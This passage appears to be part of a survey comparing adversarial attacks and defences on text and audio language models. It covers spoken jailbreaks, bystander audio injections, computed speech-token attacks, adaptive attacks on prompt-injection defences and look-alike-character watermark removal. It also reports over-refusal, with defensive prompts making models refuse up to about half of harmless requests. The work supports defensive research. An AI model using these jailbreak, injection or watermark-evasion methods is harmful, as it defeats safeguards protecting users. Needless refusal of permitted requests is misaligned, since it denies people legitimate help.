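Zhang and colleagues then applied a range of cleaning methods to recordings of many speakers and transcribed them with the recogniser VibeVoice-ASR. The middle column matters because some methods damage unattacked speech.

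| Cleaning | Word error rate, random noise | Word error rate, attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| Rounding | 3.0% | 73.4% |
| Mel spectrogram | 6.6% | 59.0% |
| Resampling | 5.3% | 55.8% |
| Denoising (DeepFilterNet3) | 1.1% | 37.8% |
| AudioPure | 8.7% | 21.6% |
| Change of speed | 57.5% | 89.9% |

AudioPure was clearly the best, as in the earlier tests on spoken digits, but it still left about one word in five wrong. The denoiser handled random noise better than AudioPure but the attack worse, so how well a method removes ordinary noise is a poor guide to how well it protects against attacks. The attack had not been tuned to any of these methods, and an adaptive version might do better. The test measured whether cleaning could restore the transcript, but WaveGuard only needs the transcript to change after cleaning. The large drops in the table suggest that it might still detect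 many of these attacks.

The same researchers also built a more robust tokeniser, ROSETok. In the first stage of training, it learned to reconstruct clean speech from speech with random noise. It also learned to match the features that Whisper's encoder produces for the clean version, so that noise wouldn't alter the meaning of its own features. A second stage added 2,000 recordings altered by the new attack. To test the result, they connected each tokeniser to a small language model and scored how well the model identified the intent of spoken commands.

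| Tokeniser | Clean speech | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, first stage | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken, an earlier design meant to withstand noise, did best on clean and noisy speech but lost most of its score under attack. ROSETok's first stage scored 62.4 without having trained on the attack, which is the strongest evidence that the new design helps. The score reached 77.9 after further training on the same kind of attack as in the test, but that training slightly lowered the score on random noise. In both cases the attacker had searched against other encoders. The reported scores don't show how well ROSETok would hold up if an attacker with access to it searched against it directly.

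## Attacks on audio language models through wording, voice and signal

The attacks in the previous section mostly aimed to produce a wrong transcript or a fixed phrase. Attackers also use sound to jailbreak audio language models, and what a transcript shows depends largely on the stage at which they change the request. The harmless request "How do I bake bread?" can illustrate this.

| What changes | Example | What a transcript shows |
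|---|---|---|
| Wording | The speaker puts the question inside a story | The story |
| Delivery | The speaker whispers, hurries or has a different accent | The original question |
| Signal | A program adds echo, or small computed changes to the samples | Usually the original question |
| Speech tokens | A program adds a computed run of sound codes after the question | The question, then probably nothing readable |

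A filter that reads only a transcript can't detect the last three changes, but it can still block a harmful request. If someone whispers a harmful question, the filter checks the same words as it would if they had spoken normally.

The main gap in transcript moderation is recordings that contain no harmful words. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, hid attacks in music, sound effects, harmless speech and speech too fast to transcribe properly. They transcribed the recordings and scored the text with a moderation service. The toxicity score was above 0.7 out of 1 when the harmful request was spoken normally, but close to zero when it was disguised.

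Speech also rules out some attacks that work in text. The same researchers converted five kinds of text jailbreak to speech. On models that process audio directly, the average success rate was 9.1%, compared with 42.7% on text models. Most of the fluent prompts were too long, since many audio encoders accept at most 30 seconds. GCG suffixes failed on a system that transcribes speech first, because they contain unpronounceable punctuation and invented words that a recogniser doesn't transcribe correctly.

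### Ten models and two defences

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues at National Taiwan University compared attacks on wording, delivery and signal. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to speech and played them to ten open models. For the three wording attacks, a language model rewrote each harmful request once per attack, either adding typical jailbreak commands, turning the request into a role-play, or placing it among unrelated harmless tasks.

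In the other two attacks, the attacker had 20 recordings of each request and succeeded if any one worked. The delivery attack varied language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. The signal attack varied properties such as pitch, tempo, noise, echo and compression, without searching for the worst possible change.

The first defence, VoiceShield, is a separate classifier that blocks recordings it labels malicious. The second is a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally, even on sensitive topics. The table gives averages over the ten models.

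| Attack | Recordings per request | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 1 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Spoken jailbreak commands | 1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Story framing | 1 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied delivery | 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Varied signal | 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
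| *Harmless requests refused* | 1 | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped almost all spoken jailbreak commands and more than halved the success rate of story framing, but it barely affected attacks that varied the delivery. The defensive prompt reduced the success rate of every kind of attack to below 10%, although it also made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless requests.

### What VoiceShield learned to recognise

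It would be easy to conclude that VoiceShield misses changes of voice because it looks only at words. In fact it never reads a transcript. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, describe a classifier attached to Whisper's encoder. The encoder produces a vector $e_t$ for each short stretch of sound, and the classifier receives their average:

$$h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t$$

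The average can contain information about tone and accent as well as words. How the classifier uses it depends on the training data, 6,310 short English clips that voice actors recorded in a studio. The malicious clips were mostly attempts to override instructions, obtain passwords or switch off safety rules. On similar clips kept aside for testing, VoiceShield was 99.16% accurate.

This training explains much of the table. VoiceShield stopped nearly all spoken jailbreak commands because they closely resemble the malicious clips. Adding these commands to harmful requests made the attacks easier to detect, and 0.4% of them succeeded, compared with 4.4% of plain harmful requests.

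Averaging may also explain the poor result for requests placed among harmless tasks. These recordings lasted 26 seconds on average, compared with six for the plain requests, so most of the averaged vectors came from harmless speech. A perplexity filter has the same weakness when it averages over a long text.

### Twenty tries and ten languages

The result for varied delivery is harder to interpret, because the attacker had 20 chances to get past the guard. On plain requests, with one recording each, VoiceShield removed about 38% of the successes. Suppose it blocked each successful recording in the delivery attack with the same probability, independently of the others. If $m$ of the 20 recordings would work without a guard, the chance that at least one still works is

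$$1-0.38^m$$

With one working recording this is 62%, but with three it is about 95%. So a guard that handled unusual voices as well as ordinary ones could produce a fall as small as the one from 45.8% to 44.1%. The table therefore can't show that VoiceShield handled unusual voices badly, though this calculation can't show how well it handled them either, because its decisions on 20 versions of one request are probably not independent.

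Language is a second complication. Feng and colleagues translated the request in the 1,717 of 2,000 recordings where the chosen language wasn't English, so the attack changed the words as well as the voice. Ranjan and colleagues warn that VoiceShield won't work reliably in other languages, so part of its failure may have little to do with accent or emotion. The signal attack stayed in English and allowed 20 tries. VoiceShield reduced the signal attack's success by 15%, compared with 4% for varied delivery.

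Small differences in these figures mean little. On three of the ten models, varied delivery succeeded slightly more often with VoiceShield than without it, even though a guard that only blocks recordings can't make attacks more likely to succeed.

### How much the voice matters by itself

Changing one feature of the voice has a small effect on average. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 246 harmful requests on twelve models. The average success rate was 22.1% with the default American voice, between 22.1% and 24.5% with British, Indian and Australian accents, and 21.5% with recordings of real people. Switching to another language had a larger effect.

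The effects on individual models were larger than the averages and went in both directions. A British accent raised the success rate on one model from 27.2% to 39.8% and lowered it on another from 38.6% to 19.1%. An attacker who can try many voices benefits from this variation even if no voice is better on average. This is probably why 20 recordings did so much better than one in the Taiwanese study.

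Delivery may matter more when the wording already works fairly well. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a speech synthesiser read the same fictional jailbreaks in a neutral voice and in five persuasive styles, such as authoritative or friendly. The table gives success rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Neutral voice | Five persuasive styles |
|---|---|---|
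| GPT-4o Realtime | 48.1% | 53.6% to 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.3% | 84.8% to 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.5% | 74.4% to 76.6% |

The effect was moderate on GPT-4o and almost absent on Gemini. The large effect on Qwen is doubtful because, for one of the three sets, the paper gives the neutral voice a success rate of 56.2% in one place and 80.3% in another. The second figure would remove most of the gain on that set.

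When the words were openly harmful, with no story around them, an urgent voice raised the attack success rate only from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. Yu and colleagues' figures suggest that delivery can strengthen an attack made through wording. This fits the data better than their stronger conclusion, that delivery alone can act as an attack.

### Prompts and checks on the answer

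The defensive prompt in the ten-model study probably worked on delivery and signal attacks because the model itself screens the request. If it recognises the words, the instruction to refuse applies however the voice sounds. The result for varied delivery is more convincing than most because the attacker made the 20 tries against the defended model.

But its effects varied greatly between models. On midashenglm-7b, the success rate of varied delivery fell from 60% to 23%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%. On Voxtral-Small, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 51%, and the success rate of hiding a request among harmless tasks rose from 39% to 50%. The smaller of the two MOSS-Audio models became more vulnerable to varied delivery.

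A defence can also check the model's answer instead of the sound. Peng and colleagues did this with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and compared it with AdaShield, a defensive prompt originally written for models that process images.

| Attack | Versions per request | No defence | Llama Guard on the answer | AdaShield prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1 | 21.5% | 0.4% | 9.4% |
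| Role-play template | 1 | 42.3% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| Persuasive rewording | 40 | 90.4% | 82.1% | 57.2% |
| Simple sound edits | 18 | 45.4% | 11.2% | 28.4% |
| Combined sound edits | 600 | 54.2% | 37.8% | 30.2% |

The last two attacks edit the recording, for example by changing its speed or adding background noise. Llama Guard reduced the success of the attack with 18 versions by 75%, but that of the attack with 600 versions by only 30%. The 600 versions also combined several edits, so the number of tries may not explain the whole difference. Still, this comparison is another reason not to attribute VoiceShield's result on varied delivery to the voice alone.

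Checking the answer had little effect on how well the models answered ordinary questions. AdaShield reduced attack success the most on average, but it lowered accuracy on a spoken general-knowledge test by up to 6.3%.

### AudioJailbreak's two kinds of attacker

Chen, Song and colleagues considered attacks by the user and by a bystander who plays a short sound after someone else has finished speaking to a voice assistant. The bystander doesn't know what that person will ask, so the researchers computed sounds that work after many different questions. In their tests, they tried to make the assistant ignore the question and reply with a fixed, rude refusal.

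The researchers first tried to remove the attack with MP3 compression, AAC compression or added noise. These methods made attacks by the user less successful, and noise helped most, but more than 20% still worked. The bystander's attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. One likely reason is that some of these recordings worked even before the researchers added any computed changes. Compression leaves speech intelligible, so it preserves a spoken instruction to ignore the user as well as the user's own question.

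They then borrowed two defences from text. One reminds the model to respond responsibly, and the other shows it examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. The table gives the higher of the paper's two measures of attack success on Qwen2-Audio. Without a defence, every kind of bystander attack succeeded 100% of the time.

| Sound that carries the attack | User, no defence | User, reminder | Bystander, reminder | Bystander, examples |
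|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken instruction | 90.0% | 63.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Sped-up instruction | 88.0% | 65.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless speech | 75.0% | 50.0% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Sound effects | 96.0% | 43.2% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Music | 96.0% | 68.2% | 42.9% | 22.9% |

Both defences failed completely when the bystander's sound contained a spoken instruction. The instruction asks for a rude sentence, which the model apparently doesn't treat as irresponsible, and none of the examples resembles it. The defences worked much better when the sound contained no instruction. Such an attack depends entirely on computed changes to the signal, and adding text to the prompt may be enough to stop those changes from working.

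The researchers also gave each request and answer to Llama Guard 3. It caught at least 94% of successful attacks by the user, including those hidden in music, presumably because the text it received included the harmful answer. But it also flagged at least half of the exchanges in which the attack had failed, often because the model had repeated the request.

Llama Guard caught none of the bystander's attacks. Chen, Song and colleagues present this as a weakness of Llama Guard, but a safety classifier isn't meant to block rude refusals. The attack harms the user by denying them an answer, and detecting that would require checking whether the response fits the question.

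### An attack on SpeechGPT's tokens

SpeechGPT converts speech into discrete tokens and processes them together with text tokens. An attacker can therefore search for a harmful sequence of speech tokens, much as GCG searches for a suffix. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for 60 forbidden questions. The program appended tokens to a spoken question and repeatedly replaced them with ones that made the answer the attacker wanted more likely. It then turned the sequence into sound and adjusted the recording until SpeechGPT's tokeniser reproduced the intended tokens.

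| Input | Average success |
|---|---|
| Harmful question, spoken plainly | 23% |
| Harmful question inside a story with a plot | 30% |
| Hand-written voice jailbreak | 75% |
| Computed tokens only, no spoken question | 83% |
| Spoken question followed by computed tokens | 89% |

The attack behind the 83% result is the hardest for a transcript filter to catch, because the recording contains no spoken question. The attacker needs both the tokeniser and the program that turns tokens into sound, as well as a score showing how close the model is to giving the desired answer. Voice made little difference, with averages of 88% to 91% across three synthetic speakers.

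Ma and colleagues tested no defences, but they suggest removing noise from the token sequence and training on attacked examples. The attack sound has to produce an exact series of tokens, so it might be fragile, as GCG suffixes often are. However, the final step of their attack already makes the tokens survive one conversion to sound and back.

### Defences inside the model

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) intervenes in the internal calculations of two audio models to stop waveform attacks, instead of judging the words or cleaning the recording. Without a defence, small computed changes to the waveform jailbroke Qwen2-Audio on 79.47% of requests and LLaMA-Omni on 91.69%. The same requests never succeeded as ordinary speech, as text or with random noise added, so the success came entirely from the computed changes.

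Their defence first finds the neurons that react most to such changes. If $A_i(x_n)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at position $n$ of a clean recording, and $\delta_n$ is the change at that position, the neuron's sensitivity is

$$\Delta A_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\right|$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence. The defence then selects the most sensitive neurons, between 0.1% and 20% of the total. It can switch them off, add a constant to their activations or replace the activations with those from a clean version of the recording. In practice there is usually no clean version, so a denoising program has to estimate one.

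Djanibekov and colleagues report robustness of up to 99% with little effect on ordinary use and no retraining. This is the best result against attacks on the waveform, but there is no obvious reason to expect it for other kinds of attack. A story read in a normal voice contains no added noise, so a denoised version would tell the same story and produce much the same activations. The replacement method also depends heavily on the denoiser, and the denoiser in the earlier tests on speech tokenisers handled random noise much better than attacks.

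According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), the developers of the ALMGuard defence found that models use different frequency bands to judge safety than to understand speech. The survey describes ALMGuard as masking or monitoring selected bands, whereas Feng and colleagues explain that it adds a small computed change in those bands to activate the model's own safety response, while leaving the words almost intact. ALMGuard therefore uses the same sensitivity to small changes as a waveform attack, but to encourage refusals.

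This signal doesn't depend on what the attacker edited, so it could in principle help against changes in wording and delivery too. It could also make models refuse more harmless requests, as the defensive prompt did. The ten-model comparison didn't include ALMGuard or SPIRIT, so it doesn't show how either would handle story framing or 20 different voices.

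## How far the level itself explains the differences

Attacks at different levels usually differ in other ways too. A typo attack and a synonym attack may change different amounts of text, distort its meaning to different degrees, and search more or less thoroughly for weak points. Any of these differences could make a defence seem to work at only one level.

### Unequal budgets

An attack's budget is the amount of change it may make. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes character and word attacks as keeping a small Levenshtein distance, counted in characters or words respectively, but ten character edits aren't equivalent to ten word edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured several attacks on BERT using news items from AG-News. The last column gives an automatic score for how much of the meaning survives, where 1 means all of it.

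| Attack | Level | Average character edits | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Character | 3.7 | 98.5% | 0.95 |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 11.8 | 60.5% | 0.78 |
| BERT-Attack | Word | 20.7 | 29.9% | 0.93 |
| TextFooler | Word | 53.2 | 79.0% | 0.84 |

TextFooler made about fourteen times as many character edits as Charmer and still succeeded less often. Counting changed words instead would shrink the difference in edits, because replacing a single word takes several character edits.

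The size of the budget can also decide which level looks more dangerous. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, varied the share of words that an attack could change in short film reviews. TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 14.56% with a limit of 5% of the words, which is one word in a 20-word review, and 82.84% with a limit of 25%. In the Charmer experiments, one character edit succeeded on 64% of reviews from the same dataset. A single character therefore looks much more damaging than a single word, but less damaging than five words. (The two groups trained their own BERT models, so this comparison is rough.)

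Character attacks can do more damage per word than word-level attacks, mainly because word-level attackers limit themselves to real words of similar meaning. A misspelling also replaces one word with another string, but without that restriction.

Automatic scores aren't reliable enough to match attacks by how much meaning they preserve. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers, character attacks changed less than 1% of the text and word attacks about 7% to 14%, but both had similarity scores above 0.97. In the table above, DeepWordBug has a lower score than TextFooler despite making far fewer edits. The scoring model probably also has trouble with misspellings that a human reader would understand.

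### Substitutions that change the meaning

People can judge meaning more reliably. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to label reviews as positive or negative, including reviews that had fooled a classifier after being altered by one of nine word-level attacks. Participants gave 28.14% of the altered reviews a different label from the original, but they also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of unaltered reviews. The difference, about 17 percentage points, is a better estimate of the attacks' effect than the full 28.14%.

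That harm varied greatly between attacks:

| Attack | Labelled as in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BAE and CLARE | 55.4% each |

Guessing between two labels would score 50%, so many of the reviews altered by BAE and CLARE no longer had a clear correct answer. If a substitution turns praise into criticism, a classifier is right to change its label, but the usual success rate counts the change as a successful attack. Counting these cases makes word-level attacks look stronger than they are and defences against them look weaker.

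This objection is weak for results that use TextFooler, because people labelled the reviews it altered almost as accurately as the unaltered ones. Those results include the experiment where training on typos gave no protection against synonyms, which used TextFooler as its word-level test. The objection is more serious for the models trained on word substitutions, because their training examples came from TextGrad. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Hou and colleagues found that 56.5% of TextGrad's attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 28.14%, since a sentence can change its meaning without changing from positive to negative.

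A later word-level attack did even worse with human judges. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that only 7% of the judged texts kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, although the automatic scores were good. Nearly all of these texts targeted an adversarially trained model, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes.

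A stricter limit on the number of changed words wouldn't necessarily make people more likely to choose the original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relationship between the two, perhaps because one badly chosen word can reverse a review's meaning.

They tested no character-level attacks, arguing that people notice typos easily and that spelling checks can reverse them. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial text, gives a similar reason for testing only word-level attacks. But Charmer defeated both spelling defences it faced once the limits on its edits were removed. People also notice synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants attributed 60% of the altered reviews to a computer, compared with 21% of the unaltered ones. There is much less evidence from human readers about whether typos preserve meaning, apart from small checks such as the one by Pruthi and colleagues.

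### Search strength and knowledge of the defence

A defence can fail against a new attack at the same level simply because the new attack searches better. Hou and colleagues compared an ordinary BERT model with one trained on TextFooler's substitutions. They used four attacks, each of which could replace up to a quarter of the words in a text.

| Attack in the test | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on TextFooler |
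|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 43.6% |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4% | 76.4% |
| BAE | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 81.8% |

Training nearly halved TextFooler's success rate but lowered those of the other attacks by only 9 to 12 points, so most of the protection was specific to one attack. Some of it did carry over to other word-substitution attacks, whereas training on Charmer's typos left TextFooler's success rate at 95%. With a rate that high, a small benefit could go unnoticed, and it might have appeared if TextFooler had been allowed fewer changes.

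The attacker's knowledge of the defence can make an even larger difference. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers used automated attacks that tried an input, scored the defended system's response, and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, a model trained to resist prompt injections had a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks and 96% under an adaptive search.

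The attacks did not have to change level to defeat these defences. Many of the successful attacks were readable instructions or stories, the kind of text the defences were meant to handle. One of the defences, MELON, runs the system a second time with a different task and looks for suspicious actions that occur in both runs. An automated search defeated it 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

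Nasr and colleagues also report attacks at two levels against one defence, a computed prompt designed to make the model refuse harmful requests. A search over tokens succeeded 96% of the time, and a language model trained to write attacks succeeded 98%. The level made almost no difference, though any difference would be hard to see with both rates so close to 100%. They warn against comparing their results between defences, because the tests differed and they chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defence.

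### Watermark removal at the same editing rate

A study of watermarks offers a fairer comparison of characters and tokens. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model adds to its output so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-written. In a common design, the preceding token determines a random "green" list containing half the vocabulary, and the model favours green tokens as it writes. The detector counts them. If $g$ of the $n$ tokens are green, the score is

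$$S=\frac{g-0.5n}{\sqrt{0.25n}}$$

A text of 100 tokens with 75 green ones scores 5, while a text with 50 scores 0.

*Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests two attacks meant to remove five kinds of watermark from the output of two language models. One attack replaces a token with a synonym, and the other changes one character inside the token. Both have the same limit on the share of original tokens they can change.

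Replacing a token can disturb two positions, because it changes that token and the green list for the next one. Putting a look-alike letter in the middle of a token usually splits it into at least three pieces, which disturbs the positions of those pieces and the next one. In a text of four watermarked tokens, replacing one leaves two watermarked tokens out of four, while splitting one into three with a look-alike letter leaves two out of six. The same process may help explain why extra tokens were associated with lost answers in the Laya study.

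When attacks edited 10% of tokens at random positions, character changes removed three of the watermarks from 16.7% of texts on average, compared with 7.4% for synonym swaps. The other two watermarks were weaker, and the rates were about 73% for character changes and 66% for synonym swaps. When the attacks could edit half the tokens, both types of edit removed most of the watermarks almost every time.

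Zhang and colleagues also ran a guided version, which trained a copy of the detector and used it to choose the positions. Averaging their results over all five watermarks and both models gives the following success rates at the 10% limit:

| Edit | Random positions | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a token | 31% | 39% |
| Change one character | 39% | 65% |

Character changes worked better than token changes, whether the positions were random or guided. But a guided token attack did as well as a random character attack, so a study that compared only those two would have found no effect of level. The guided character attack used mainly look-alike letters, the most effective character edit, which may account for part of its advantage.

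The character attack removed more watermarks than the token attack and did less damage to the text. On a scale from 0 to 3, fifteen readers gave the unedited texts an average of 2.63 for quality, the texts with changed characters 2.24 and the texts with replaced tokens 1.26. If both attacks were allowed to do equal damage, the character attack's lead would probably be larger.

The result does not extend easily to other tasks. A watermark detector depends on the exact tokens, so scrambling them defeats it, but a model whose task depends on the meaning of a text might still recover that meaning from the altered tokens.

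The study also tested adaptive attacks against four cleaning methods: spelling correction, removal of unusual characters, Unicode normalisation, and turning the text into an image and reading it back. The attacks still succeeded 63% to 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the ordinary attack did against the same cleaners, so it is unclear how much the adaptation helped. Their normaliser was also weak, since standard normalisation leaves Cyrillic look-alikes unchanged. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that the cleaning that was near-perfect in some earlier tests would work as well against an attacker who knew the cleaner.

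### Code models and the opposite result

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, came to the opposite conclusion about characters and words. They tested six models that write Python functions, editing either the task description or the code supplied with it, and concluded that word-level edits do the most damage and sentence-level edits the least.

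Their main evidence is the relative drop in the share of problems a model solves. If $p_0$ is that share before the edit and $p$ the share after it, then

$$\text{drop}=\frac{p_0-p}{p_0}$$

The median drops vary so much that they support almost any ranking. HumanEval and MBPP are standard sets of programming problems, and CodeGen refers to the two-billion-parameter version of the model, trained mainly on Python.

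| Model and edited text | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval descriptions | 12.20% | 24.08% |
| Llama 3, MBPP descriptions | 4.61% | 24.06% |
| CodeGen, MBPP descriptions | 33.66% | 0.32% |
| Llama 3, MBPP code | 2.95% | 0.17% |

In the first row, CodeGen solved the same median share of problems, 0.23, after character-level and word-level edits. The drops differ because the study took its edits from two toolkits, ReCode and OpenAttack, and seems to have used a different starting share (the share solved before any edits) for each. A share of 0.23 is a drop of 7.32% in one case and 44.78% in another, which implies starting shares of about 0.25 and 0.42. Half of the word-level edits came from the toolkit with the higher starting share, compared with only one of the five character-level edits.

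The problem with the third row is different: the edited descriptions may never have reached CodeGen. Two of the word-level attacks changed none of its results on MBPP, although they cut the score of its multilingual version by more than half.

Using only the edits from ReCode avoids the mismatch in starting shares. Among its edits to task descriptions, word edits have the larger median drop in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and character edits in the other five. This split is very weak evidence that either level is worse.

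The study's definitions of the levels are also inconsistent. Swapping letters in a function's name counts as a character-level edit, but adding typos to the name counts as a word-level edit, and changing the name's grammatical form counts as a statement-level edit. Liu and colleagues checked 381 edited examples by hand and found that the OpenAttack edits sometimes damaged the meaning, but they didn't make sure the damage was equal across levels.

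Words plausibly matter more in this task than in watermark removal, because the model has to understand the description. Tao and colleagues' result for missing content words suggests this, but the code study's numbers are too irregular to confirm it.

### Findings that survive these checks

Some differences between levels follow from how a defence works, so the attack's budget and search method can't explain them. For example, a certificate for word substitutions doesn't cover an inserted space, and a perfect spelling corrector doesn't change a correctly spelled synonym.

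The best experimental evidence that the level itself matters comes from cases where two defences have opposite strengths against the same attacks. In the Laya study, adversarial training worked far better against new injected sentences than against Unicode edits, while the informed cleaner, whose designers knew which kinds of edit to expect, worked best against Unicode edits. If the Unicode edits had been stronger overall, both defences should have done worse against them.

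Evidence that a defence failed is also more reliable than evidence that it worked. The perplexity filter in front of Gemini caught no readable attacks, and an attacker who knew about the filter would have had no reason to do worse. The filter's success against random-looking strings is less certain, because Chen and colleagues' adaptive search got past a perplexity filter every time. The low attack success rates reported for many other defences are uncertain for the same reason, since they were measured using fixed attacks that didn't adapt to the defence.

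Ranking the levels by how dangerous they are has much less support, because the order can change with the budget, the search method and the task. A large gap between two attacks also does not show that the level caused it. In the matched codec comparison, for example, much of the gap probably existed before compression.

### An experiment that would isolate the level

A better test would use one model and one set of texts, with several attacks at each level. Researchers would run each attack without a defence and then against cleaning, adversarial training, smoothing and detection. If the defences' results varied as much among typo attacks as between typo and synonym attacks, the level would explain little about which defences work.

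Human readers would set the budgets. For a film review, the researchers could allow edits only if at least 95% of readers still gave the review its original label and rated its meaning as nearly unchanged. This might permit several typos but only one synonym substitution in a given review. A jailbreak has no label to preserve, so readers would instead judge whether the new prompt was a request for the same harmful information and whether the answer supplied it.

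Every attacker would know the defence and could send the same number of queries to the defended system. A typo search would still be less thorough than a synonym search, because a sentence has far more possible typos than suitable synonyms. The researchers should therefore report the success rate after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and check whether it was still rising at the end. Human attackers should also take part, because humans collectively succeeded every time on a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

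The test should also separate the effect of the visible edit from the effect of the change in tokens. Both typos and synonyms vary in how many tokens they change, partly because a rare word may take several tokens. If each defence worked equally well against typos and synonyms that changed the same number of tokens, tokenisation would explain most of the difference between the two kinds of edit. If the defences still worked better against one kind, the level would matter in some other way, perhaps because a defence needs context to recognise a misleading synonym but not to undo a typo.

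## Choosing and combining defences

A defender rarely knows which attack will come, but usually knows which parts of the input an attacker can write to. A sensible procedure therefore starts with every channel through which text or sound from an untrusted person enters the system. For each channel, the defender lists the levels at which an attacker could edit the input and picks a defence for each level. The defender then tests the whole system on kinds of attack that weren't used to design it, and reports results for the level where the system performs worst alongside the average.

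### From channels to levels

An attacker can change the text of a typed forum post at all four levels, but a menu with fixed options allows no changes to the text. A caller to a voice agent controls the wording, the delivery and the waveform. The caller can't enter speech tokens directly, but the attack on SpeechGPT showed that a recording can carry them.

Guesses about which channel is most dangerous can be wrong. Khan and P listed four input channels to their decision model, Laya: the message, the descriptions of the options, the list of options, and the character encoding. They expected the descriptions to be the weakest point because developers write the rules there. Yet adding an instruction to an option's description worked on only 1.6% of texts for the fine-tuned model, compared with 36% for new commands in the message. Results also varied with the message's language. Injected English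 sentences succeeded on 52% of messages in other languages, but on 30% of messages in the four test sets used for development. A defender should therefore measure each channel on realistic inputs before working to protect it.

The experiments in earlier sections suggest a first defence to test at each level.

| Level | Defence to test first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Replace look-alikes and delete invisible characters | Misplaced spaces; damage to text in other alphabets |
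| Word | Train on word substitutions | Lower accuracy on ordinary text |
| Token suffix | Perplexity filter that checks short stretches | Suffixes computed to get past it |
| Prompt | Check the meaning of the text, or the action the model proposes | Wrongful refusals |
| Waveform | Rebuild or denoise the speech | Louder attacks; some damage to clean speech |

The test should use whole kinds of attack that were withheld from training, because withholding only a single attack makes the test much easier. Shen and colleagues withheld one word-level attack but trained their detector on three others, whereas Khan and P withheld whole kinds of attack.

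### An invented example

Suppose a forum uses a classifier to remove abusive posts and is considering three defences. All the success rates in this example are invented.

| Defence | Character | Word | Sentence | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: character cleaning and training on synonyms | 2% | 8% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| B: vote over several rewordings | 22% | 24% | 29% | 25% | 29% |
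| C: training on a mixture of attacks | 30% | 18% | 36% | 28% | 36% |

Of the three defences, A has the lowest average attack success rate but the highest maximum. An attacker who discovers that rewritten sentences get through will stop using typos and succeed half the time. Defence B is the best against an attacker who can choose the level of the change.

An attacker who can see whether a post was removed may do even better by trying again at another level. The success rate is then the share of posts for which at least one of the three versions gets through. This lies between the largest of the three rates and their sum, so between 50% and 60% for A and between 29% and 75% for B. If the three attacks succeeded independently of one another, the rate for B would be

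$$1-(1-0.22)(1-0.24)(1-0.29)\approx 58\%$$

and the rate for A would be about 55%, which puts A slightly ahead again. The three percentages can't settle which defence is better against this attacker. The forum would need to record, for each post, which of the attacks worked.

### SHIELD and the attacker's search

A defence has a better chance of working at several levels if it targets something that the attacks have in common. Most attacks on classifiers try many versions of a text and keep the edits that move the score in the right direction. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, tried to disrupt this search. They replaced the last layer of a trained classifier with $K=5$ small networks and combined their outputs $\tilde y_j$ as

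$$\hat y=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j w_j \tilde y_j$$

The weight $w_j$ depends on the input, and $\alpha_j$ is partly random. Every edit the attacker tries therefore changes the weights as well as the text, which makes it hard to tell from the score which edit was effective.

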